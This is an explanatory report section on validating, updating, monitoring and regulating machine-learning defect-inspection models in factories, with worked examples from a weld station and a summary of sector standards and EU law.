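The team, from Polytechnique Montréal and the inspection firm Sycodal, worked on inspection systems for two products. One system checks the logos and text printed on popsicle sticks. The other inspects boxes of glass bottles from above for broken necks or, when the bottles are upside down, cracked bases. The engineers developed each system's classifier with about 1,200 images, around half of them showing defects. They aimed for an F1 of 95% and required at least 90% in validation before trying a model on the line.

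| | F1 before release | F1 on the line |
|---|---|---|
| Popsicle-stick prints | 93.2% | 45.7% |
| Glass bottles | 93.3% | 76.6% |

The line figures come from 356 images of sticks and 455 of bottles. The team collected the images during on-site testing, in periods chosen because the model was failing. The figures therefore show how far performance can fall, but not how far it usually does.

The update has three steps:

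1. A confidence filter discards images on which the model is unsure. To reduce overconfidence, the software first divides the model's raw scores by a constant T, which it fits on validation images. With raw scores of 4 for "good" and 0 for "defective", the confidence in "good" is 98% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 2. The cut-off is the lowest confidence at which the model reaches 95% F1 in validation, which was 0.79 for the sticks and 0.58 for the bottles.
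2. A distribution filter discards images unlike the original training images. An autoencoder reduces each image to 64 numbers, and a histogram adds the share of pixels in each of ten brightness ranges per colour. An isolation forest, the method that isolates unusual images by random splits, then rejects outliers. The team tuned it to accept slightly blurred, brightened or sharpened images and reject heavily altered ones.
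3. The software fine-tunes the current model on the remaining images for at most 50 passes through the data, instead of the original 200. It monitors progress on a mix of old and new images so that the model doesn't forget the old ones.

The published rates show how well the filters cleaned the labels.

| | Images kept | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| Sticks, no filter | 100% | 24% |
| Sticks, confidence filter | 82% | 20% |
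| Sticks, both filters | 59% | 15% |
| Bottles, no filter | 100% | 33% |
| Bottles, confidence filter | 96% | 32% |
| Bottles, both filters | 37% | 15% |

Filtering by confidence alone hardly helped with the bottles, because the model was confident in its wrong labels. Abbassi and colleagues report that wrongly labelled images that passed the filters made up less than 9% of the self-labelled data, but that is a share of all images from the line. Among the images the model learned from, about one label in seven was wrong.

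| | F1, original validation images | F1, line images |
|---|---|---|
| Sticks, original model | 93.2% | 45.8% |
| Sticks, updated without filters | 91.7% | 48.8% |
| Sticks, updated with filters | 88.0% | 59.7% |
| Bottles, original model | 93.3% | 76.6% |
| Bottles, updated without filters | 80.2% | 71.4% |
| Bottles, updated with filters | 93.8% | 79.1% |

The filters did prevent harm on the bottle line, where the unfiltered update lowered the score on the original images by 13 points. The largest gain was 14 points, on the sticks, but the resulting F1 of 59.7% is still far too low to use. The updated model's 88.0% on the original images is also below the team's own 90% minimum for release. The line score includes the images used for fine-tuning, so the gain on the next day's production could be smaller.

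The causes of the failures matter more than the scores. A damaged ink dispatcher had smudged the stick prints, whereas the defects in the training images were mostly pale, off-centre or incomplete prints. On the bottle line, the camera's exposure was wrong for the ambient light, and the model did little better than chance on a new defect, an open mark in the body of the bottle. Abbassi and colleagues recommend alerting the maintenance team and also using the updated stick model, because the next prints will probably be smudged too. But once someone repairs the dispatcher, the line will return to the kind of print on which the updated model does worse, so the alert alone is the better response if the repair takes a day.

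The filters also discard the most informative images. They removed most images of bottles with the new mark, and the team acknowledges that repeating the update would never teach the model a new kind of defect. A person should label those images instead, as the expert does for unusual welds in the Osram system.

### Updates with labels from people

He, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Defect Detection Framework for Industrial Photovoltaic Systems*, describe a system that relies on experts for labels and automates most of the rest. It looks for defects in solar panels by photographing the glow they give off when a current passes through them. Experts label a sample of production images, and the system starts an update for any of four reasons:

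- Routine retraining fails, for example because the score stays more than two points below its reference for two weeks.
- New types of defect appear.
- The images drift.
- A scheduled update is due.

Retraining starts only when several statistical signs appear together or one persists over two evaluation periods, which is meant to avoid false alarms. A language model then writes complete training programs, runs them and builds on the best. A new detector goes into use only if it beats the current one on a fixed set of held-out images, and the plant can go back to the previous version. Updates have occurred about every one to two months, mostly because of new defect types.

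On the company's own images, the resulting detector reached a mean average precision of 49.5%, against 47.0% for one tuned by human experts. It found more of the defects (50% against 46%), but more of its marks were false. The held-out set has only 90 images, and the search appears to have chosen its best program on the same images used for the reported score, which favours lucky candidates. The weld plant would have the same problem if it tried many versions on one test set. A model with a true catch rate of 90% has a 4.7% chance of passing a 29-defect test without a miss. If engineers try 18 such models and their misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 58%. Similar models make similar mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, but the plant should still keep a second set of defects for the final decision only.

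### Forgetting earlier products

An update can also damage performance on products that haven't changed. Marcjan, Wilk-Kołodziejczyk and Corizzo (2026), in *InCLAD*, trained nine anomaly detectors on one product after another and, after each step, tested them on every product so far. Detectors that were simply updated on each new product had an average AUROC of 0.588, little better than the 0.5 of guessing. Versions designed to retain what they had learned about earlier products averaged 0.737. The benchmark doesn't include changes of camera or quality standard, which factories also face.

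Most of the better versions use replay, which mixes stored images of earlier products into each update. Others keep a separate reference set for each product and score a part against the closest set. A plant normally knows which product is on the line and should use only that product's set, because a defect in one product may look like a normal feature of another.

In *Multi-Level Feature Fusion for Continual Learning in Visual Quality Inspection*, Bauer, Geng and colleagues (2026) used the gearbox images from the data-splitting study to adapt networks to five groups of components in turn. Freezing the pretrained network and training only a small classifier on top reduced forgetting, especially when they kept few old images. With 1,000 old images, training the whole network worked slightly better for three of the four designs. Because storage is cheap, keeping the old images is the simplest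 protection against forgetting.

### Reference sets that absorb faults

Refreshing the reference set looks like the mildest update because the network doesn't change. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, point out that correcting a model through retraining and revalidation can take weeks to months in regulated manufacturing. In their method, a quality engineer checks a rejected part and, if it is good, the software adds patches from its image to the reference set that PatchCore compares new parts with.

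In a simulation on 15 products and materials, the AUROC for toothbrushes on images the engineer had never corrected rose from 0.826 to 0.972 after about 13 reviews. But it stayed flat or fell for six products, and for a metal grid it dropped from 0.866 to 0.819. Even for these products, the score rose on the reviewed images, because the detector was comparing them with stored copies of themselves. A plant that measured success on corrected parts would therefore have seen only improvement. Adding only patches that differed enough from those already stored solved the problem for every product except the grid.

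The method biases the detector toward missing defects, which matters for safety. PatchCore's score depends on the distance from a patch to its nearest stored patches. Adding stored patches can shorten that distance but never lengthen it, so every score, including those of defects, either stays the same or falls. At a fixed threshold, an addition can therefore remove false rejects and cause missed defects, but it can't catch any more defects. Abbas and colleagues offset this by recalculating the threshold after every correction. They also tried to correct missed defects by removing stored patches, but this had almost no effect, and a version aimed more precisely at the missed defect badly damaged the detector.

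The simulated engineer never made a mistake. A real engineer who labelled one defective part "good" could add as many as 784 patches, ten times the starting set of a detector built from ten images. The rule that admits only unusual patches would not keep out the defect, since the patches that show it are likely to be the most unusual.

Defects can also get into the stored set without a labelling mistake by an engineer. PatchCore usually stores about 1% of the available patches, selecting each to be as different as possible from those already chosen so that the set covers every kind of normal appearance. Chae, Wang and Qin (2026), in *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection*, put defective parts into 5% of the training images. Defect patches were 16 to 41 times as common in the stored set as in the training images, because the selection rule favours rare and unusual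 patches. Random selection caused no such excess.

A filter that kept only the half of the images most similar to the others removed nearly all the defect patches and, averaged over products, made the detectors better at locating defects in all 12 comparisons. Keeping 80% of the images worked even better, although it usually left some defect patches in. A plant should therefore judge a reference set by how well the detector finds defects as well as by the set's purity.

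This kind of filter fails when a tool wears slowly, because the new parts all have the same fault and so resemble one another. In the earlier nozzle example, the average seam narrowed by 0.01 mm a day, seams below 1.70 mm could break, and the plant refreshed the reference set every five days.

| Refresh on day | Average width in new set | Detector rejects seams below | Change from previous set | Change since release |
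|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.95 mm | 1.795 mm | 0.05 mm | 0.05 mm |
| 10 | 1.90 mm | 1.745 mm | 0.05 mm | 0.10 mm |
| 15 | 1.85 mm | 1.695 mm | 0.05 mm | 0.15 mm |
| 20 | 1.80 mm | 1.645 mm | 0.05 mm | 0.20 mm |
| 25 | 1.75 mm | 1.595 mm | 0.05 mm | 0.25 mm |

From day 15 the detector accepts some dangerous seams. Comparing each new reference set with the previous one shows the same small change every time, but a limit of 0.10 mm on the total change since release blocks the refresh on day 15. Archived worn parts help only if they are close to the safety limit, because the detector keeps rejecting a 1.60 mm seam until day 25 and a 1.69 mm seam until day 20. Only a part within 0.005 mm of the limit would reveal the problem on day 15. The most direct safeguard is to measure every candidate reference part with a gauge.

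Erkinov recommends refreshing the reference images for carpets on a schedule, because yarn lots and dye batches change. This is sensible for dye changes, but a scheduled refresh can also add the effects of a worn machine to the reference images. Control Design describes systems that learn a new baseline from live production at each product change, since a product may run for only four to six hours. If the nozzle is already worn at startup, the system learns the resulting narrow seams as its baseline.

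Jourdan encountered this problem when monitoring a sieve in the pigment factory. The monitor detects vibration changes that indicate a tear, and because batches differ so much, it trains a new model on the first two hours of each one. It can't detect a tear that is already present during training. The factory's experts consider the sieve intact in those hours, and the monitor has run alongside the existing manual checks. It detected both tears that had occurred by the time of the thesis.

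### Should the model be frozen?

The argument for freezing a model is that test results apply only to the version the plant tested. Every update creates a new version, and the plant can't repeat the tests after every update, so a model that keeps updating itself would always be running without valid test results.

Test results depend on production conditions as well as on the model. When a line drifts, earlier results become weaker evidence of performance even if the model is unchanged, as happened with the Osram classifier within a month. This is a reason to retest the model, but it doesn't justify deploying untested updates.

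Even a small update to a model may have more than a small effect. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) defines a negative flip as a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and notes that in extreme cases these include images on which the old model was highly confident.

The third premise is the weakest, because software can rerun thousands of archived images within minutes. But those images contain only known defects, and each successive pass is weaker evidence because engineers adjust the model to the same images.

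An adapting model is justified only if the line changes, a frozen model gets worse as a result, the line's own data can repair it, and waiting for a tested update does more harm than using an untested one. The first condition is true of most lines, and the second is true often enough to take seriously. The third is doubtful for defects that escape inspection, because nobody labels them and the model's own labels are least reliable where it is failing. The Montreal results show both the possible gain and the drawback.

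The fourth premise depends on how soon someone tests the update. Suppose the weld station's catch rate has fallen to 90%, and retraining and testing take ten working days. An untested update is available immediately, with an 80% chance of restoring the rate to 98% and a 20% chance of lowering it to 80%.

| | Expected escapes in 10 days | Expected escapes in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the tested update | 100 | 200 |
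| Use the untested update, never test it | 56 | 336 |
| Lower the threshold while waiting | 20 | 120 |

The untested update is better for the first ten days but worse over 60, because nobody discovers the bad case. Lowering the threshold is better than both, though it adds about 1,000 false rejects a day for ten days, which the plant can send to X-ray. A plant that freezes its model can therefore still act while it waits. If the model no longer separates good and bad parts at all, lowering the threshold won't work, and the plant has to inspect by another method.

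Even the supplier in Control Design argues that no quality engineer should accept a system that changes its behaviour without explicit control. The supplier's "self-learning" product learns at startup and then stays fixed until someone approves an update. Some regulators bar models that keep adapting during use from critical applications.

### A second model that takes no decisions

Versioned releases are a compromise between a frozen model and one that keeps learning in production. A frozen model decides which parts ship, while a second model learns from newly labelled parts and scores the same images. The station records the second model's verdicts but doesn't send them to the PLC. Software engineers call this parallel operation a shadow deployment. A fixed copy of the second model can replace the first only after the plant has requalified that copy.

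Suppose the current and new models each miss two bad welds a day, one of which both miss, and each wrongly reject 199 good welds, 100 of which both reject. They disagree on 200 welds a day, 198 good and two bad. If the plant X-rays those 200, it finds one bad weld that the current model accepted and one that the new model would have accepted. A daily random audit of 200 accepted welds would find a bad weld only about once every 49 days. Random audits are still necessary, though, because X-raying disagreements can't find the bad weld that both models accept.

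*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) offers some evidence that shadow running finds faults that isolated tests miss. In its experiments on robot software, shadow running exposed 25 additional problems per run, some of which appeared only under live timing. An inspection model does a simpler job, but it can also fail because of timing, for instance if a larger network takes longer than the 500 milliseconds available on the vial line.

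*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), on software development for products that contain AI, describes a further step, the canary release, which sends a small share of the traffic to the new version first. In a factory, that share is made up of parts that will reach customers. The weld plant can reduce the risk by rejecting any part that either model rejects during this period. In the example above, this lowers escapes to one a day but raises false rejects to 298.

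### Regression tests and approval

A regression test checks that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. The plant runs the old and new versions on the same archived defects and compares their results part by part.

| 299 archived defects | New model catches | New model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old model catches | 291 | 2 |
| Old model misses | 5 | 1 |

The catch rate rises from 98% to 99%, but the two negative flips need investigation. If both are full-length gaps, the new model may miss that whole type of defect. The improvement is uncertain because the models differ on only seven parts. If they were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur 45% of the time.

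The archive should contain every product still in production, every kind of defect, every customer-reported escape, and parts close to each safety limit. Archived images are quick to rerun, but they test only the model, so after a change of lamp, lens or camera the plant has to run the physical parts through the station again. To claim 99% detection, the plant still has to test 299 fresh defects without a miss.

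That requirement limits how often a plant can update. A plant that produces few defects should update rarely, and only for a reason that justifies the cost of making test defects.

Someone who didn't develop the model should review its negative flips (parts the old version classified correctly and the new one doesn't) before approving the release, because a good score alone isn't sufficient. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) covers models that control machines, with several versions competing at each retraining. Before the developers made operator trust part of the scoring, operators rejected 23% of the versions that had passed on accuracy. Operators can be wrong too, but their objections are an easy way to discover what the test set leaves out.

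### Rollback and records

Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, suits an update that turned out badly. It doesn't help when the production line has changed, because the old model was already failing for that reason. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* argues for rolling back the whole configuration, not just the model. At the weld station, this includes the threshold, the reference set, the image preparation, the camera settings and any rules that follow the model. Restoring the old model with the new model's threshold could triple the escapes, as the replaced lamp did.

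Rolling back the software does not restore the earlier hardware. If a technician has changed the lens since the old version was in use, nobody has tested that version with the new lens, so the plant should run its challenge parts before restarting the line. It should also practise rollbacks in advance.

Each change record should state what changed and why, which data the engineers used and who labelled them, the test results, who approved the release and when it took effect. It should also list every negative flip, meaning a part that the old model classified correctly and the new one does not. Control Design recommends logging the model version with every inspection result. It also recommends recording which operator made each correction and using corrections only in later updates, so that they never change the running model.

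If a plant records which model version inspected each part and then discovers that a version in use for three days was missing full-length gaps, it can narrow the search to the 60,000 welds that version inspected. If it also kept the images, it can run them through a better model and X-ray the suspicious parts first. Without a version number for each part, it has to treat everything since the last trustworthy test as suspect.

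## Standards, regulation and the assurance case

Few laws specify how many defects a plant must test or how often it must run challenge parts. Legislators mostly require a safe product or a controlled process, and detailed advice on trained models is found in drafts, guidance notes and voluntary standards. A voluntary standard can become binding if a customer writes it into a contract or a regulator makes it a condition of a licence.

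### Medicines

The most detailed text on trained models in manufacturing is *Annex 22*, a draft from July 2025. PIC/S, a co-operation scheme of medicines inspectorates, worked on it with the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The draft would add a chapter on AI to the European rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP), which also apply to foreign factories that export medicines to the EU. It covers models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as one that decides which vials ship.

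Only frozen models with deterministic output, meaning that identical inputs always give identical outputs, would be acceptable in that role. A classifier that gives a vial image a defect probability of 0.93 is deterministic if it gives that image 0.93 every time. Generative models, including large language models, would not qualify, so a drug maker could not use a multimodal generative model to clear flagged vials.

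Before release, the firm has to describe the images the model will receive, including rare variations, and divide them into subgroups such as defect types. It has to set the acceptance criteria before testing starts. Each subgroup needs enough test data for "adequate statistical confidence", but the draft gives no number. A kit with five types of particle in three sizes has 15 subgroups, and showing 90% detection in every one takes 15 × 29 = 435 different vials without a miss.

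The criteria must also at least match the performance of the process the model replaces. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, objects that most organisations have never measured the error rate of their human process. Makers of injectable drugs, however, have a human benchmark from the Knapp comparison. The rule sets only a minimum. Inspectors have about a 4% chance of seeing a 50 µm particle in a 10 ml vial, so a model that detects 5% of them would satisfy the rule for that size. If such a particle can harm a patient, the firm needs its own stricter limit.

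PIC/S also wants firms to lock test data away from developers and record how many times they have used it. That count helps show whether a version may have passed by luck. A small firm that can't separate its staff may let someone who has seen the test data work on the model alongside a colleague who hasn't. The colleague can stop that person from copying files, but the person may still remember which fibres the last version missed.

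In service, the firm should regularly check the model's performance to detect changes, such as in lighting, and measure drift in the input images. The draft suggests sensitivity, the share of defects caught, as one performance metric. It doesn't prescribe a way to measure sensitivity in production, so the firm will need challenge vials or audits of accepted vials.

After any change to the model, the system or the process, the firm must evaluate whether to retest, and it must justify a decision not to. Changes to the objects the model inspects also count, so a new glass supplier would trigger an evaluation even if the inspection station were unchanged.

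The draft has no legal force yet. The software vendor Scilife says that until it takes effect, firms must apply Annex 11, the existing GMP annex on computerised systems, which does not mention any particular technology. Drapeau reports that no final version existed on 11 August 2026 and that EMA's inspectors planned to send one to the European Commission in the last quarter of the year.

The ban on adaptive and probabilistic models may not survive. Comments on the draft suggested support for allowing generative AI, and EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to discuss possible safeguards. In the workshop notice, *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked experts how to validate adaptive models and whether some critical decisions should stay off limits whatever the safeguards. It was particularly concerned about uses where deficiencies are hard to detect but have a high impact on patients.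 Final inspection of vials fits that description, so it will probably be among the last uses allowed.

According to Drapeau, the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 proposes a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for one defined use. The agency can also act under existing law, as it did in April 2026 when it sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit. That case did not involve inspection, but the same duty of review applies to the people who release a batch after a model has inspected it.

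### Nuclear inspection

Nuclear operators have the most developed route for approving an inspection method, and it predates machine learning. ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), the fifth version of a document first issued in 1995, works roughly like this:

1. The parties agree on the component, the types and sizes of defect to find, and the objective.
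2. The inspection firm writes a technical justification, which collects all the evidence that the method works, such as physical reasoning, models, laboratory studies and field experience.
3. The firm identifies the essential parameters, meaning those that significantly affect the result, and the range within which each may vary.
4. Inspectors try the method on test pieces with known defects. In an open trial they know where the defects are, and in a blind trial they don't.
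5. A qualification body assesses the evidence. It can be an independent organisation, an independent part of the operator's own organisation, or a panel set up for one case.

The qualification is valid only within the agreed ranges. At the weld station, lamp brightness would be an essential parameter. If engineers had shown that the station works with the lamp dimmed by up to 20%, fading by 25% would put the station outside its qualification, even if nobody had noticed a missed weld.

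Technical justification is used because statistical proof for every kind of defect often takes more test pieces than anyone can make. It uses physical reasoning to show why the results on a few difficult flaws apply to the rest. In its 2021 recommendations on machine learning, ENIQ expects the justification of a trained model to rely more on experimental evidence than on physical reasoning. The model therefore needs more test defects, although technical justification was designed to reduce the number needed.

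As further evidence, ENIQ suggests measuring how much the model's performance depends on its training data. The weld plant could train five versions, each without a different fifth of the images, and test them all on the same bad welds. If four versions catch about 98% and one catches 91%, the model probably learned to recognize some kind of defect from a handful of images left out of that version's training. The plant should collect more images of that kind before it relies on the model.

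Once a model is trained and frozen, ENIQ treats it like any other inspection software, with a version number and controlled revisions. Its recommendations do not cover models that keep learning after qualification.

ENIQ says its methodology is neither a code nor a standard, and the parties decide whether an inspection needs qualification. It advises them to consider qualification when poor performance would have safety or economic consequences, or when the technique is new. The weld station would meet both conditions, but no nuclear regulator supervises the plant, so its managers or customers would have to require qualification.

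### Aerospace and other X-ray inspection

Aircraft manufacturers X-ray castings and welds, and software increasingly helps people read the images. ASTM's *Standard Guide for the Qualification and Control of the Assisted Defect Recognition* (2021) is voluntary and covers such software in any industry. It applies only to systems whose code and parameters stay fixed after qualification. A deep-learning model can qualify if its training ends before qualification.

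The guide also leaves out software that makes the final decision without human review. ASTM considers many of the concepts relevant to such systems but warns that the systems may need additional tests or controls. The weld station accepts 19,703 parts a day that nobody looks at, so the guide does not cover it. A vendor who claims to follow the guide for a fully automatic station is using it outside its scope. ENIQ's recommendations cover fully autonomous analysis.

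### Ships

Classification societies set technical rules for ships and check that ships meet them. Two have published voluntary guidance on machine learning. The Lloyd's Register guidance specifically covers non-destructive examination and leaves responsibility for the result with qualified people and their organisations. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) is more general. It does not cover the integration of a model into a larger system, which is where many faults at an inspection station arise, such as a dirty lens or an altered exposure setting.

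The most useful idea in the second document is a set of four operating states, which a plant can define before anything goes wrong.

| State | Meaning | At the weld station |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The system works as intended in the conditions it was designed for | The grey tile reads close to its validation value |
| Degraded | A fault impairs the system, but it can continue without immediate risk | Engineers lower the threshold and X-ray the additional rejects |
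| Fall-back | The system is outside its limits, and safeguards have reduced the risk to a minimum | The station stops accepting parts, and the plant inspects them another way |
| Contingency | The system is outside its limits, and the safeguards have failed | Bad welds have shipped, and the plant traces them by model version |

If a plant decides in advance which readings move it from one state to the next, its staff don't have to negotiate those changes with the production manager while the line is running.

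### Cars

Car-industry rules treat an inspection station as a measuring instrument. IATF 16949, the industry's quality-management standard, requires a statistical study of the variation in the results of each type of inspection equipment that a supplier relies on. Suppliers must also identify, control and verify challenge parts, which are known good or defective parts used to test the station. The standard is legally voluntary, but most large carmakers require their suppliers to meet it.

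Equipment that only accepts or rejects parts is usually tested by running about 50 parts through it three times and comparing its verdicts with each part's known condition. A widely used manual from the American industry body AIAG sets acceptable limits of 2% for misses and 5% for false alarms. If 16 of the 50 parts are defective, they produce 48 verdicts, and a single miss gives a rate of 2.1%, so the station must catch every defective part on every run to stay within the limit.

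Passing the test is weak evidence, because a frozen model's 48 verdicts give little more information than one verdict on each of 16 parts, which is enough to show a catch rate of only 83%. The method was designed for gauges and human inspectors, whose readings vary between attempts. Carmakers may approve other methods, and a supplier of safety-critical parts should ask them to accept a larger test with different defects.

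### The sectors compared

| Sector | Before release | In service | After a change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Independent test data, and results at least as good as the process replaced | Checks of performance and input drift | Evaluate a retest, and justify not doing one | Draft, with older binding GMP rules in force |
| Nuclear | Technical justification, often with trials | Essential parameters within their ranges, and a watch on false calls | Qualify the new version | Guidance that national regulators may adopt |
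| Aerospace and other X-ray work | Qualification of a model whose training has ended | Controls that match the degree of reliance on the software | Fixed code and parameters | Voluntary guide |
| Ships | Assessment of risks, data and model | Monitoring and fall-back plans | Repeat the risk assessment | Advisory |
| Cars | Repeated verdicts on known parts | Challenge parts | Validate the change before use | Voluntary standard that customers impose |

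The medicines, nuclear and X-ray documents all assume that the model is frozen, for the reasons given in the previous section. None of them gives the number of defects needed to prove that the miss rate is low enough for a particular danger, so the plant and its customers still have to decide that number.

### Is an inspection model a safety component under EU law?

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and it places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In product safety, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in the Act, or a safety component of such a product, and if that product must also be assessed by an independent body before sale.

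*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) changed the definition of a safety component with effect from 27 July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure may endanger them.

The weld station's model could reasonably be classed as a safety component. The plant uses it to keep dangerous seat frames from reaching passengers, and a missed defect can injure someone. Lawmakers excluded systems intended solely for "non-safety related aspects" of quality control, which suggests that the exclusion does not cover checks for dangerous defects. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count both false negatives and drift as failures that can make a system a safety component.

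The argument against treating the weld model as a safety component is stronger. The Commission describes a safety component as part of the regulated product, and its examples work inside the product during use, such as a camera that stops a robot when a person enters its cell. The seat frame leaves the factory without the weld model, which is part of the inspection station. What matters is therefore whether the model's failure makes the station dangerous, and a missed weld defect does not put anyone near the station at risk.

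The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, leads to the same conclusion. Its safety requirements protect people in the danger zone in or around a machine, not people later harmed by a defective product, such as a passenger whose seat breaks. Its list of products that need special assessment procedures includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A frozen model that only sorts parts performs no safety function for the machine and hardly counts as self-evolving. Most inspection stations therefore meet neither condition and are not high-risk.

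The answer changes if the same camera also stops the line when a hand enters the reject chute, because the model then protects people near the machine. It may also change if the model is installed in the product, for instance to watch for worn parts on a train. The vendor's wording matters too, since its instructions and sales material define the system's intended purpose. The second route, through the danger that a failure causes, does not depend on what the vendor wrote.

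The Commission issued its draft guidelines, which are not binding, in May 2026, before the definition changed. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. An explicit example of factory inspection in that version would settle most of the doubt.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | New definition of a safety component |
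| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products, including the matching requirements for machinery |

Lawmakers also removed machinery from the products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes as the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The AI Act's list of product laws does not include medicines legislation, so a vial inspection model falls under GMP rules.

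The same boundary appears in ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on functional safety. It covers AI in or around the control systems that keep equipment from hurting people. It applies to the weld station only if the model also protects people, for example by detecting a hand in the reject chute.

EU law regulates the safety of the car and the inspection machine, but the AI Act probably does not require the weld plant to know the inspection station's miss rate, which leaves a gap in protection for passengers. If the plant wants to show that the station is safe enough, it has to put together the argument itself.

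### An assurance case for the weld station

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides one top claim into sub-claims and attaches evidence to each. For the weld station, the top claim could be that the station misses at most 5% of the welds that could break in use, for as long as it is used to decide which parts ship.

The 5% has to be justified. With 100 bad welds a day, it allows 1,250 escapes a year. On the earlier assumption about injuries, that means 1.25 injuries for each year of production. The load test at the end of the line would cut this to 0.125, or one injury in eight years of production, so the assurance case has to include the load test as a condition. A named person has to decide whether one injury in eight years is acceptable, because testing cannot settle that.

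| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the station catches at least 95% of bad welds at release | It caught 293 of 299 unseen bad welds, which shows at least 96%, and all 29 full-length gaps | Test welds that are easier than those the line makes |
| Drift: expected changes don't reduce the catch rate | It caught the same 293 with the lamp dimmed by 20%, and technicians replace the nozzle at a seam width of 1.90 mm | A cause that nobody tested, such as a driver update |
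| Monitoring: the plant notices a fall quickly | With 30 fresh challenge parts a shift, a fall to 90% raises an alarm within a day 93% of the time, and auditors X-ray 200 accepted welds a day | A kind of defect missing from the challenge set |
| Change: no untested version decides what ships | The station logs the model version for every part, and a reviewer signs off each negative flip | A change that nobody recorded |

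An assessor is usually less sure of the top claim than of each sub-claim supporting it. If she is 95% sure of each of four sub-claims and her doubts about them are unrelated, she can be only 81% sure that all four hold. If the doubts are related, that figure could be anywhere from 80% to 95%.

The weakest part of the case is the assumption, behind the whole table, that the plant knows what kinds of bad weld its line makes. If the model accepts all four welds a day spattered by the cracked nozzle described earlier, the line makes 104 bad welds a day and the station misses six, or 5.8%, so the top claim is false. Yet the challenge parts include no spattered weld, the average drift score hardly moves, and the model version hasn't changed. The auditors X-ray only about 1% of accepted welds, so they would take about 25 days on average to find a spattered one, and about 100 would have passed the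 station by then.

The load test can repair this link if the plant counts the welds that fail it. Each bad weld that breaks there is one the station missed, so the test supplies the true labels that monitoring normally lacks. It normally breaks about 1.8 welds a day. With the spattered welds it would break about 5.4, or 27 in a five-day week instead of 9, and the plant would notice within days. This works only if spattered welds break under the test as often as other bad welds, which the plant can check once it has a few. The count then belongs in the monitoring row, with a limit above which the line stops.

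### Can the case become paperwork?

Critics of assurance cases object that people write them to justify a decision already made. The British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 had a safety case when it caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who wrote the safety case had missed the fire hazard and that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The risk assessment that Amneal wrote before releasing its fibre-shedding infusion bags is a smaller example.

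The objection holds for assurance cases that no evidence could contradict. A case is more useful if its writers set each limit before they see the results, as PIC/S requires for acceptance criteria, and state which observation would make each claim false. At the weld station, three missed challenge parts in a shift or 20 load-test failures in a week would suspend the case, and the station would stop accepting parts until someone found the cause. A case that has not stopped the line in several years deserves suspicion, since even a station that works properly should produce an occasional false alarm.

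The assessor's independence matters as much. ENIQ's qualification bodies show how a plant can arrange it. The seat maker's engineers would be good candidates for the weld plant because their company bears part of the cost of an escape. Researchers have little direct evidence that writing an assurance case prevents injuries. But at the weld plant, writing down the assumption about known defects exposed a weakness that none of the four sets of evidence would have revealed quickly, and the plant could fix it by counting something it already had.
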